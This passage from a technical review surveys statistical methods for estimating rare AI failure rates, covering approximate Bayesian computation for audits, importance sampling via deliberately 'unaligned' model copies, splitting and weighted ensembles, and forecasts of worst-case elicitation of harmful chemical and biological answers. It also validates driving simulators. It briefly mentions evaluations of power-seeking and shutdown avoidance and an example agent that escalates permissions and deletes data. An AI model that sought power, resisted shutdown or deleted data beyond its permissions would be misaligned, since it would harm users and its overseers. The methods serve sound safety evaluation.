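|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5.1 | about 160 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.8 | about 260 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.86 | about 540 | 13.1 |

They recommend 20%, although the amount of computation differs little. The analyst also has to tune the size of the proposed changes, because large changes mostly fail to match and small ones produce nearly identical samples. They advise aiming to accept 20% to 40% of proposals.

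Step 3 simulates a new audit for every proposal, which is a deeper problem that tuning can't solve. The method still works well when matches are rare because the prior is vague, as in the clean audit with a uniform prior. There, four levels would find the right region with about 4,600 simulations, compared with 10 million for plain rejection.

In the audit with ten task types, randomness in the simulation makes matches rare even at the best parameters, where a new simulated audit has a 1 in 3 million chance of matching all ten counts. The chains stop moving long before the tolerance reaches zero, and 6,400 simulations are far too few. *Rare event ABC-SMC²* (Kerama, Thorne and Everitt, 2022) describes the same breakdown in a related method that also simulates new data for each proposal. As that method's tolerance shrinks, its acceptance rate falls to zero and the sample fills with duplicates.

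### Splitting over the simulator's random inputs

Prangle, Everitt and Kypraios (2016), in *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation*, deal directly with unlucky random draws. They treat the simulator's output as fully determined by the parameters and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. For each parameter setting, they search for random numbers that make the output resemble the real data.

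The search uses the same kind of levels as before. The computer draws many lists of random numbers, keeps those that give the closest outputs, copies them and changes each copy slightly while staying within the current tolerance. The product of the shares kept estimates the match probability for that one parameter setting. With a match probability of 10⁻⁶, 100 lists per level and six levels that each keep 10% of the lists, the estimate would have a relative error of about 80% if the changes made the lists independent again. The search would need 100 initial simulations and five rounds of changes, each of which may need several attempts per list. Plain simulation would need about 1.5 million runs for the same precision.

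An error of 80% is tolerable because the estimate is only one step in a longer calculation. The algorithm proposes new parameters, estimates their match probability and multiplies it by the prior. It then decides whether to move to the new parameters by comparing this product with the one for the current parameters. If the estimates are right on average, the accepted parameters follow the same ABC posterior that plain rejection would give. The researchers recommend choosing the tolerances in a trial run and then fixing them, mainly because this saves time by letting the computer abandon poor parameters after fewer levels. Choosing new tolerances for each parameter setting also introduces a small bias, but this bias did not noticeably affect their results.

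The method scales much better than plain ABC as the number of summaries, q, increases. Plain ABC's computing time grows as ε⁻ᑫ, while Prangle and colleagues argue that theirs grows roughly as q² · (log 1/ε)² for continuous data. The number of levels depends on the logarithm of the match probability, and each level needs more lists when there are more levels, to stop errors from accumulating.

### Tests on numbers, smallpox and networks

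Their first experiment used 25 numbers from a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation, without reducing them to summaries. As the tolerance shrank, the time per sample rose steeply for plain ABC and much more slowly for the new method. At large tolerances, plain ABC was faster. The sum of squares is a sufficient statistic here, so nobody would need to match all 25 numbers in practice, but the example shows how much computing time it takes to do so.

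The second experiment used a smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, that infected 30 people in a population of 120. The data were the times between removals (recoveries or deaths). Prangle and colleagues fitted three versions of a standard epidemic model, using 200 to 400 lists of random numbers per level. Each analysis took at most six hours on a desktop computer. At the same tolerance, an ABC method that simulated a new outbreak for every proposal took at least 12 minutes per acceptance, while their method took less than 2 minutes.

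Kerama and colleagues later replaced the single chain of parameter settings with a population of settings, each with its own lists of random numbers. The settings all move to smaller tolerances together, which requires less tuning. They compared this version with a standard sequential ABC method on samples of 25, 50 and 100 numbers from a normal distribution cut off at zero, giving both methods the same running time. With 100 numbers, the standard method used 25 million parameter settings, and the new one used 1,000 settings with 2,000 lists each. Over 50 repetitions at each sample size, the new method's estimates centred on the true value and varied less, while the standard method's were biased because it could not reach a small enough tolerance.

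They also tested a model of protein networks, which grows a starting network of 20 nodes to 100 by copying nodes. The random choices made during growth are hard to adjust because their number depends on earlier choices, so the researchers adjusted only the starting network and simulated the growth as usual. The estimates of both parameters were still closer to the truth than the standard method's, so controlling part of a simulator's randomness can be enough to help.

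### Which audit simulators allow this

An auditor who writes the simulator can build in the necessary control by having the program take its random numbers as an input and use each one for a fixed purpose. One number might set the failure rate of prompt 37, another might determine whether its fourth run fails, and a third might determine whether the grader notices. Changing one number then changes only one part of the audit. Setting a random seed isn't enough, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated audits.

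Small changes to the numbers should also cause small changes in the result. Prangle and colleagues rejected a common, faster way to simulate epidemics because changing one early event altered everything after it. Instead, they gave each person a fixed infectious period and a fixed resistance to infection. An audit simulator has the same problem if one early failure corrupts a repository that all later runs use.

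Failure counts cause another difficulty because they are whole numbers, so a small change to the random numbers usually doesn't change the distance. The smallpox analysis performed poorly for this reason until the researchers added a term for how close people were to being infected. An auditor could likewise add a term for how close simulated runs came to failing. If that term applies only while the counts disagree, it guides the search without affecting which audits finally match.

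Kerama and colleagues point out that rewriting a simulator to take its random numbers as inputs may be impractical when a researcher has developed the code over several years. The researcher can still use ABC-SubSim, which only needs to set parameters and run the program, but its chains can get stuck.

A commercial model interface usually gives the auditor no control over the random numbers behind each reply. An auditor who uses the real model inside a simulator may instead be able to save the conversation, files and tool states partway through a run and continue from that point several times. For this to work, the interface must accept earlier turns as input, and the auditor must be able to reset the tools. It doesn't work for a hosted agent whose memory or working files stay with the provider.

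Researchers have already applied splitting to language models' outputs, but to estimate failure probabilities, not to match an audit. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) adjust the random numbers that generate the prompts, so their method needs only prompts and replies (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) resume partly written replies, which they choose using the model's internals (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

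### Errors that a smaller tolerance leaves in place

Splitting can't recover information that the summaries have lost. In the example with five failures in five sessions, a faster algorithm that compared only the totals would reach the same wrong probability for the Poisson model.

Keeping every detail can also bias the estimate if the algorithm stalls before it reaches an exact match. *Using Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation for Efficient Posterior Assessment* (Vakilzadeh, Beck and Abrahamsson, 2016) reports that shrinking the tolerance drove the estimated amount of random noise to zero. Simulated noise almost never matches the real noise, so simulations with less noise are closer to the data.

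The same thing can happen with failures. Suppose an auditor compares the ten-failure audit with simulations prompt by prompt and adds up the differences. A simulated audit with no failures has a distance of 10, while one with ten failures usually has a distance of 20, because it misses the ten real failures and adds ten on other prompts. ABC-SubSim would probably stall near a distance of 10, where almost all the samples are audits with no failures. Under the log-uniform prior, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 85,000, although the agent failed once in every 1,000 runs. Comparing only how many prompts produced one failure, two failures and so on avoids this, and it loses no information when the prompts are interchangeable.

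A wrong simulator can also match the data closely and lead to confident errors. Vakilzadeh and colleagues simulated a structure shaken by a scaled-down record of the 1940 El Centro earthquake, then ran ABC-SubSim with three models that each left out part of the true physics. The structure lost energy through damping and, in stronger shaking, through *yielding* (permanent deformation).

In the weakest shaking, the structure moved at most 1.875 cm and never reached its yield point of 2.0 cm, so the data showed only that the yield point was above 1.875 cm. Yet a model without damping put it at 1.86 cm, with the samples tightly clustered around that value, because the model could account for the energy lost to damping only through some yielding. Reaching that fit took nine levels of 20%, an acceptance probability of about 1 in 2 million. In the strongest shaking, a model with damping but no yielding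 compensated with too much damping, estimating it at 0.198, almost ten times the true value of 0.02.

The tolerance at which the algorithm stalls can indicate that the simulator is wrong. In the strongest shaking, the algorithm stopped at a tolerance of 0.0084 for the model without yielding, but reached 0.0011 for a model that included yielding but no damping. An auditor could run the same algorithm on audits generated by the simulator and see how small a tolerance it reaches. If it stalls at a much larger tolerance on the real audit, the simulator is probably wrong. This check doesn't catch a simulator that fits for the wrong reason, such as one that attributes clustered failures to bad prompts when debris from earlier runs caused them.

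## Language models that can be sampled at will: estimating rare outputs directly

ABC works from the results of a finished audit. An auditor who can still query the model can instead estimate its failure probability directly, without the stand-in simulator, the prior or the tolerance. Counting rare failures takes many runs, so since 2024 several groups have tried to get useful estimates from far fewer.

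Most of these methods estimate only part of the failure rate p = Σ D(x) · r(x), where D(x) is the probability of prompt x and r(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Some use random prompts and a model that always gives the same reply to each, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. Others fix one prompt and estimate its r(x) from random replies. An auditor who wants p has to combine both parts.

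### Rare tokens and importance sampling

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a deliberately simple version of the problem. They feed a model random strings of tokens and ask how often its most likely next token is one particular token. The token needn't be harmful, only rare enough that its frequency is hard to estimate by ordinary sampling, but common enough to count with a large enough computation.

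*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reuses Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which has eight input distributions and small models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to estimate the true probabilities, which is barely enough for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion turns up about four times, so the value the benchmark treats as true has a relative error of about 48%.

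Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, D′, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

estimated p = (1/N) · Σ D(x)/D′(x), summed over the sampled inputs that fail.

For example, a coding assistant might fail on 1 in 100 database migrations and 1 in a million other tasks, with migrations making up 1% of its work. An auditor with 10,000 test runs spends half of them on migrations and sees about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is migrations' share of real work divided by their share of the test runs. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. With 50 failures, the estimate has a relative error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to see as many failures. The other tasks contribute only 1% of the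 failure rate, so missing their failures usually has little effect on the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased as long as D′ gives every failing input some chance of appearing, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the auditor guesses badly and gives migrations only 1 run in 100,000. About 99% of such audits find no failure and return zero. About 1 in 1,000 find a failed migration, whose weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000 puts the estimate at 1 in 10, a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates balance the zeros only when averaged over many audits, so they don't help an auditor who runs one.

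Wu and Hilton's importance samplers search for token strings that trigger the target token. For the rarest target tokens, the samplers often find none, so the estimate is zero. They also need the exact probability of every input under the original distribution, which is easy to calculate for random tokens but unknown for real users' messages.

Wu and Hilton's other approach avoids the zeros by working with *activations*, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token. It splits each recorded activation into a component that points towards the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder, so a thousand recorded activations yield a million combinations. This assumes the component and remainder are independent, which is only approximately true, and the estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

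### The worst queries instead of the average

An ordinary evaluation records one pass or fail per query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply shows the behaviour being tested, which is r(x) in the formula for p. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and a single test would almost always score it as safe.

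The largest elicitation probability in a sample grows with the number of queries, because a larger sample reaches further into the tail. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the value that only 1 query in n reaches. They forecast it in three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability r into a score, −ln(−ln r), which rises with r.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
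3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

A straight line in these units means −ln Q(n) = K · n⁻ᶜ, where K and c are positive constants from the fit. So each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same proportion.

This invented example fits a line through just two points. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the worst query has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 5 between these points, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by 5/6. The last column repeats the forecast with the worst query's probability doubled.

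| Queries | Worst query | Worst query, if the observed maximum were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 760 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 180 |

A twofold difference in one observation has become a difference of about fourfold. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

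For their main test, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of several Claude models would respond to a query with one fixed harmful answer, a measurement that takes a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% were.

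The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses must involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

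The line's advantage over the bell curve was bigger when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a high threshold that no query in the evaluation had reached. The line's forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve's by 3 to 4. The researchers also tested a different kind of behaviour, using 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts of the share of prompts that would make the model choose the bad answer were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve.

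In ABC terms, Jones and colleagues have chosen a different summary statistic, the worst queries instead of the mean. Suppose one model fails with probability 1 in 100,000 on every query. A second fails 1 time in 100 on 1 query in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, so the total number of failures can't distinguish them in a large audit that samples one reply per query. The failure probability on the worst query does distinguish them, since it is 1 in 100,000 for the first model and 1 in 100 for the second. The difference matters if somebody finds the bad query and repeats it, because 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure from the second model and a 0.1% chance from the first.

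The worst query is a poor guide to the overall chance of failure, though. A million queries to the first model almost certainly produce a failure, although no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. For n queries drawn at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the mean elicitation probability, so the spread around that mean has no effect. The tail still matters because much of p may come from queries too rare to show up in the evaluation. If 1 query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of one half, such queries add 5 in a million to the failure rate, and an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one.

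Forecasts beyond the evaluation depend on the assumption about the tail. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* shape, for which the straight line holds. Their data support this assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked whether it does.

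Extrapolating a line from the highest scores would fail if the evaluation missed a rare group of bad queries. Suppose 1 query in 5,000 is in a language that safety training barely covered, and the model answers half of those. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of them. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and a line through them doesn't reflect the failures in that language.

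The method produces a single line with no uncertainty interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. An auditor could use ABC to estimate the uncertainty by simulating evaluations under tails of several shapes and keeping the simulations whose ten highest scores resemble the real ones. The width of the resulting interval would show how much the answer depends on the assumed shape, though the estimated probability of hidden pockets would depend on the prior.

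### Making failures common by altering the model

With the prompt fixed, importance sampling works on replies instead of inputs. The auditor samples from an altered version of the model that fails often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what makes an altered model suitable. If a share h of its replies fail, the relative variance of the estimate from N replies is

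(1 − h + χ²) / (N · h),

where χ² measures how unevenly the alteration boosts different failures. If half the replies fail and every failure has become more likely by the same factor, χ² is zero and 1,000 replies give a relative error of about 3%, however rare the failure is in the original model. If the alteration boosts some failures and neglects others, χ² can be enormous.

To get such a model, Reichherzer and colleagues treat the versions before and after their secure-code fine-tuning as two points on a line. They sample from a point on that line beyond the earlier, less safety-trained version, where the failure is common. They choose this point without labels, by measuring how far the replies drift from the earlier version's. Then they use about 1,000 labels on a single batch.

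That batch gives both the importance-sampling estimate and a second estimate, which extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate back along the line to the original model. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failures in the batch change along the line, so no second batch is needed. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000.

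The two estimates have different weaknesses. Reweighting works well on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form. A version that used about four times as many labels had a typical error of 19%, compared with 36% for extrapolation. Longer functions can fail in several ways, and the altered model doesn't always produce the failures that matter.

In one such task, a direct count found 21 failures, a rate of about 1 in 8,000. None of the failing programs in that count appeared in the altered model's batch. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was 50 times too low, because an interval calculated from a batch can't account for failures the batch doesn't contain. Extrapolation was only 31% too high. In another task, a single rare failure had such a large weight that the reweighted estimate was 11 times too high.

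An auditor can compare the two estimates and treat a large gap as a warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that either is accurate, because on one task both were too low, by factors of 8 and 24. The evidence also comes from just one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

Yang and colleagues build the altered model by training a copy of the original. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for drifting from the original, and the penalty increases when the weights become too uneven. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, mostly by estimating how often a given token appears somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens.

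For GPT-2 token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than counting, including training. Once the copy was trained, 128 replies were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

Yang and colleagues checked their answers for these events by adding up the original model's next-token probabilities along ordinary replies, which gave the true values to within about 1%. An auditor with access to those probabilities could do the same without training a copy of the model. The trained copy is meant for events without such a shortcut, where its gains were smaller. When three given words had to appear in order, the largest gain was for an event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, where using the copy took 35 times fewer replies than counting. When the words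 could appear in any order, it took at most 11 times fewer. For the most common of the ordered events, at about 1 in 390, counting took about 60 times fewer replies than using the copy, because training alone used 38,400.

Yang and colleagues report that Angell and colleagues' method of steering activations needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting to estimate the probability of harmful outputs that occur about once in 10,000 samples. The method first requires examples of the harmful output, which are hard to get if the output is rarer than that.

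### Guiding the search with an intermediate score

Multilevel splitting and related methods leave the model unchanged and devote more computation to runs that seem to be heading towards a failure. They need an intermediate score that measures how close a run has come to failing. In structural engineering, this might be how far a beam has bent, but there is no obvious equivalent for a half-written reply.

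The *weighted ensemble* of Liu and colleagues pauses a batch of replies at regular points, groups them by a score and divides the computation more evenly among the groups. Suppose 100 half-written replies each carry a weight of 0.01, and 5 of them have turned hostile. The method continues 50 copies of the hostile replies and only 50 of the calm ones. Each hostile copy now has a weight of 0.001, so the group's total is still 0.05. If 1 in 10 hostile replies ends in a failure and calm ones never do, the batch will contain about five failures with a total weight of 0.005, which is the correct rate. An ordinary batch of 100 would have a 39% chance of containing a failure.

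The estimate is unbiased for any score, even a useless one, because the weights in each group add up to the same total as before. The score affects only how much the estimate varies. Liu and colleagues measured this on a story prompt that leads a small model to write toxic text about 1 time in 80,000, using 14,336 replies per run.

| How the method groups partial replies | Efficiency compared with counting | Runs that returned zero |
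|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 0.38 | 6% |
| By internal activations first, then by toxicity | 2.16 | 3% |

The toxicity score does worse than plain counting because the opening of a story rarely shows how it will end. Activations contain clues to the ending earlier in the story. Even the best version only halves the number of replies needed, and the estimate from a single run still has a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The reported error of 4.2% is for the average of 40 runs.

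Results on larger models are more encouraging, though the events were less rare. For three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, failure rates measured by direct counting were between 0.25% and 3.8%. The activation-based version had errors of 14% to 26% with 1,024 replies. Grouping by the harm score alone gave errors of 32% to 61%.

Weighted ensembles also stay more accurate if the auditor later changes the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the replies, so more of them counted as failures. Estimates from the existing weighted-ensemble samples were within about 14% of the true values. Two methods that had targeted the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, because they had rarely sampled the replies that now counted.

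*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a splitting method to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem. The method explores the model's final activations, using the margin between the target token and its strongest competitor as its score. This score is ideal because the event has happened when the margin reaches zero. But the method can't draw new activations from real inputs, so it draws them from a smooth distribution fitted to recorded ones. The estimate is poor if that distribution fits poorly in the tail. Some of the activations it finds may also not correspond to any text. The method rarely gives an estimate of zero and has less bias than recombining activations, but its errors vary more from token to token. The evidence comes only from models with one to four layers.

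Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn the score from labelled examples. They pass each reply through a separate judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and measure how close the judge's internal activations lie to those of known violations. Replies beyond a chosen distance form a region that only roughly matches the real violations, so they correct for the mismatch:

violation rate = probability of the region × precision / sensitivity.

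*Precision* is the share of the region that consists of real violations, and *sensitivity* is the share of all real violations that fall in the region. If precision is 80% and sensitivity is 60%, the auditor multiplies the region's estimated rate by 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33, to estimate the rate of real violations.

The average error depended heavily on the choice of distance. The best distance gave 2.6%, while another, which had worked well on images of handwritten digits, gave 56.6%. The correction also depends on the type of attack. When Wang and colleagues moved to a second type but kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%.

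Those small errors are measured against reference values that are themselves uncertain by about 28%. The reference values are also rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the success rate of attacks, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. An auditor could have counted the successful attacks directly. The share of attackers is harder to learn, and the method doesn't estimate it.

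Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever being more than 20 times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can be too low, and such a limit would be more useful for safety.

A poor intermediate score resembles a poor summary statistic in ABC, since both treat outcomes as alike when they differ in ways that matter. Unlike ABC with a poor summary, a weighted ensemble with a poor score still reaches the right answer with enough replies. Even so, 91% of the runs with random grouping returned zero. The learned distance is closer to the ABC case, because more sampling only measures the wrong region more precisely, so the auditor has to rely on the correction.

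Yang and colleagues face the problem in training. They advise choosing a score that covers every way the failure can happen, even if it also covers harmless replies. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward any delete command. False positives waste some samples, because the final count excludes them. But if the score doesn't cover some way of failing, that failure may never appear in the samples, and nobody could tell from them that it was missing.

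### How the scoring rule picks the winner

The ranking of these methods can depend on how their errors are scored. A common choice is the squared relative error, which is 81 for an estimate ten times the true value but never more than 1 for an underestimate. A method that always answers zero therefore scores better than one whose estimates are always 2.1 times the true value. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement by this measure, because most of its estimates were far too low. They instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of runs, and count a zero as an infinite error.

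*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of rules with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At one setting, errors of the same factor in either direction cost the same. At another, the cost is

R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate,

apart from a small adjustment that keeps the cost finite when the estimate is zero. Here an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4.

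Under the balanced rule, splitting in activation space beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. Under the rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily, recombination won because its estimates are usually too high.

This effect can be strong. A method whose estimates are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half has an average loss of 4.1. A method whose estimates are always 20 times too high has a loss of 2.0, although it is further from the truth every time. The second method may well be safer for deciding whether to release a model, but it would be misleading as a measurement. An auditor who wants caution can get it more openly by reporting the best estimate with an upper bound.

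Many auditors should weight underestimates more heavily than overestimates, for the same reason that an ABC tolerance is more dangerous after two observed failures than after none. They should choose the weighting before they see which method it favours.

### Which methods work with outputs alone

An auditor who sees only text can't reweight replies, because the weights require the model's token probabilities. But the auditor can reweight prompts if they set the prompt distribution, because the weights D(x)/D′(x) don't involve the model, as in the example of the database migrations.

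The research on "five-nines" reliability (99.999% correct answers) takes this route. It uses templates for school maths problems whose details can vary, and gradually learns which versions a model tends to get wrong. Sampling more of those versions reduced the number of model calls by a factor of up to 156. This works because failures are clustered, so a small part of the input space accounts for most of the errors, though the same clustering weakens an ordinary audit. One of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is available only through a commercial interface. The templates define the pattern of use, so to apply the method to real users, an auditor would first have to find out what they ask.

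Jones and colleagues' forecasts can also work without token probabilities, by sampling each query many times. They tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries and at least 100 replies to each, checking every reply for a keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would pass 50% in three quarters of cases. But this took at least a million replies, and 100 replies can't measure an elicitation probability much below 1 in 100. The more accurate result therefore applies to failures that are fairly common on the worst queries. The researchers suggest reducing the sampling by dropping queries that are clearly not among the worst.

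| Source | Approach | Access needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast the worst queries | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | 72% of main forecasts within a factor of ten |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Extrapolate from less safety-trained variants | Token probabilities of two versions | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Yang and colleagues | Train a copy that fails often | Model weights | Over 800 times less computing on very rare token events |
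| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Splitting in activation space | Internal activations | Less bias than recombination, more scatter |
| Liu and colleagues | Weighted ensemble | Resumable replies, plus activations for the best results | 0.38 to 2.16 times the efficiency of counting on one prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned distance to failure | Replies, plus the internals of a separate judge | Errors of 2.6% or 56.6%, depending on the distance |
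| Five-nines research | Learn which prompts fail | Replies and a known prompt distribution | Up to 156 times fewer model calls |

The learned distance also needs only replies from the model under test, since the activations come from a judge that the auditor can run. A weighted ensemble needs an interface that can continue a half-written reply. Without activations, it must use a score of the text so far, and on the toxic-story prompt this was less efficient than counting. Eshra and colleagues' splitting method doesn't need activations or the ability to continue a half-written reply.

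An outside auditor's practical options are therefore mostly methods that search over prompts. These methods estimate how often the model fails on a distribution the auditor has specified, and they require a model that can still be queried. If only logs remain from a version the company has since replaced, the auditor can't use these methods, but ABC is still an option.

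## Simulated driving tests: when the simulator cannot match the road

Test results describe a system's behaviour only under the conditions of the test, no matter how many times an auditor queries it. Developers of automated vehicles have worked on this problem for years. They can test driving software on far more simulated journeys than real ones, but the simulated roads, sensors and drivers are all models, and any of them can be wrong.

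Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than the road gives false confidence because it misses failures that would happen in traffic, while a harder one gives false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as crashes or near misses. Many more reported on sensing and perception (107) or on driving behaviour such as speed (96), but a simulator can do well on both and still give the wrong crash rate.

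### Fitting simulated drivers to recorded traffic

An automated vehicle in a simulator needs human traffic around it. *Car-following models* supply part of that traffic by calculating how each simulated driver speeds up or brakes behind the car in front. Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, fit a widely used one, the Intelligent Driver Model, to recordings of real drivers. It sets a driver's acceleration to

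a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and s the gap to the car in front. The gap the driver wants is

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)),

where s₀ is the gap in standing traffic, T the time the driver likes to keep behind the next car, Δv the speed at which the gap is closing, and b a comfortable rate of braking. With commonly recommended values, a driver at 30 metres per second wants a gap of 50 metres behind a car at the same speed, and about 97 metres when closing at 5 metres per second.

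Real drivers don't follow the formula exactly, so the simulator adds a random term to the acceleration. Kong and colleagues infer six parameters for each driver: v₀, s₀, T, a, b and the size of the random term. A second version of the simulator has a seventh, for how long a random deviation lasts. They simulate thousands of drivers with known parameters and train a neural network to estimate a posterior distribution over the parameters from a driver's movements. The trained network can then produce a posterior almost immediately from fifteen seconds of recorded driving. Like ABC, the method needs no formula for the likelihood, but it has no rejection step and no tolerance. Kong and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used ABC on car-following models.

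On ten-second stretches of German highway traffic, the version with lasting deviations predicted the gap with a typical error of 2.5 metres, compared with 3.4 metres for the better of two older methods. The older methods used one set of parameters for all drivers, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting each driver separately.

Nobody can check the inferred parameters, because a real driver has no known value of T to compare them with. For one driver, the version with independent deviations inferred a large standing gap and gentle braking, while the other version inferred a smaller gap and harder braking from the same recording. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as useful for prediction, not as facts about the driver. The test is also a weak measure of safety, because ten seconds of ordinary car-following rarely include a near miss. A simulator can predict gaps well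 and still produce too few near misses.

### Comparing near-miss rates

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares the failure rates themselves. Here, one use of the vehicle is a scenario, meaning a short driving situation.

The test has two parameters. The first, ε, is the largest acceptable difference between the failure rate estimated in the simulator and the one estimated on the road. The second, α, is the acceptable chance that the difference is larger than that. The simulator passes if

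Pr(|simulated rate − road rate| < ε) > 1 − α.

This ε is not the tolerance in ABC.

In their invented example, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.05, so the near-miss rates on the road and in the simulator must be within two percentage points of each other with 95% confidence. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. If the difference follows a normal distribution around its observed value, the chance that it is within two points is 83%, which is below 95%, so the simulator fails. The developers first run more scenarios and then improve the simulator.

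| Simulator | Near misses | Rate | Chance of being within 2 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% | Fails |
| Original, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% | Fails |
| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 95.1% | Passes |

Even if the developers ran the original simulator forever, it would still fail at a rate of 2.55%, because the chance would level off at 92%. The improved simulator passes narrowly. With 57 near misses instead of 58, the chance would be 94.6% and it would fail.

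The developers then run the improved simulator on 50,000 scenarios and get 1,415 near misses. The rate is 2.83%, with a standard error of 0.074 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval is for the simulator's failure rate, and it doesn't include the 3.4% measured on the road.

### Why more simulation doesn't close the gap

Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between the simulator's estimate and the road estimate into three parts: the sampling error in the simulator, the sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true rates in the simulator and on the road. Running more simulations reduces only the simulator's sampling error.

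| Simulated scenarios | Standard error of the simulator's rate | Standard error of the gap to the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.38 points | 0.89 points |
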